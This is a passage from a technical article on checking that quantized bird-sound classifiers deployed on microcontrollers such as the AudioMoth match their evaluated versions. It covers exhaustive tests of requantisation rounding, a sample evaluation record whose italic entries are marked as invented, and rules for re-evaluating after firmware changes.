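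Proving that two runtimes agree on the same 8-bit file is much easier than proving that a trained model agrees with its conversion. Integer sums are exact, so two correct kernels can differ only in how they requantise the total. In TinyChirp's first layer, each total is a fixed bias plus nine products, which sum to between −291,465 and 291,465. Each filter therefore has fewer than 600,000 possible totals, and a desktop computer can try all of them with both rounding rules in seconds. In the layer with the longest sums, each filter has about 200 million possible totals, which is still few enough to try them all.

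If the two rules agree on every total, the layer's requantised outputs agree for every possible sound. The check covers only the rounding rule. Engineers still have to run stored clips on the device to look for faults elsewhere in a kernel, such as the memory error that Yadav found on the ESP32-S3.

### A sample record

The record below describes DrongoNet-Micro on an AudioMoth, a combination that Zabidi and colleagues had not tested. It uses their figures where they apply. The entries in italics are invented to show how much detail the record needs.

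| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Trained model | DrongoNet-Micro, training run with seed 1234, SHA-256 *4be1…70c9* |
| Deployed file | 6.26 kB, 8-bit inputs and outputs, SHA-256 *a93f…16d2* |
| Conversion | TensorFlow *2.15.0*, post-training, all-integer operations |
| Calibration data | 500 validation clips, list of file names with SHA-256 *07c8…be45* |
| Firmware build | *Version 1.3*, SHA-256 *d250…8f1a*, covering program, model and settings |
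| Runtime and compiler | TensorFlow Lite Micro *commit 5e2b81c*, CMSIS-NN *6.0*, *GCC 13.2 with -O2* |
| Requantisation | *Rounds twice, checked for every possible total* |
| Front-end | 16,000 samples per second *without resampling*, window 1,024, step 256, 16 mel bands from *80 to 8,000 Hz*, *natural logarithm* |
| Threshold | Save if the score is at least 90/256, *chosen on validation clips* |
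| Device | AudioMoth *1.2.0*, *medium gain*, *standard plastic case* |
| Test data | 5,000 SEABAD test clips, half with birds, list with SHA-256 *e61d…390b* |
| Result | 34 of 2,500 bird clips missed, recall 98.64%, *recall for each species attached* |
| Test on the device | *All 5,000 raw clips, every value before the softmax identical to the reference* |
| Tolerance | *At most 6/256 below the evaluated score, at most 3/256 above it* |
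| Valid for | Southeast Asian birds, *not tested with this microphone in the field* |

The record must name the calibration data so that another laboratory can rebuild the model file. It must give the threshold as the first quantized score that passes, because "0.35" doesn't specify how scores are rounded. The list of test clips is as important as the score, because without it nobody can repeat the comparison after an update.

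The laboratory should keep the 5,000 evaluated scores, which take one byte each, with the record. It should also sign the whole document so that a later reader can tell whether someone has edited the tolerance to fit a new build.

### When a change calls for a new evaluation

After any change to the firmware, the team should run the stored raw clips on a recorder of the same type and compare the scores with those in the record. The result determines what to do next:

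1. If every score is identical, the evaluation still applies. The team adds the new firmware hash to the record.
2. If some scores differ but all are within the tolerance, the overall result still meets the requirement. The team lists the flips by species and re-evaluates any species that has lost detections.
3. If any score is outside the tolerance, the team evaluates the new build on labelled clips, as it would a new model.

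Retraining needs no separate rule, because a retrained network's scores will almost always fall outside the tolerance. The comparison is meaningful only if nobody used the stored clips for training.

When only the threshold changes, the team can recalculate recall and precision from the stored scores and labels in a few seconds, without running the network again.

Testing on stored clips can't show how a new microphone, case, gain setting or region affects the classifier. Measuring these effects requires new recordings made under the new conditions and labelled by someone who knows the local species.

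Each comparison has to use the scores from the original evaluation, not those of the previous update. If the team compared each update only with the version before it, three updates that each lowered a score by three steps would all pass a limit of six steps, even though together they lowered the score by nine.
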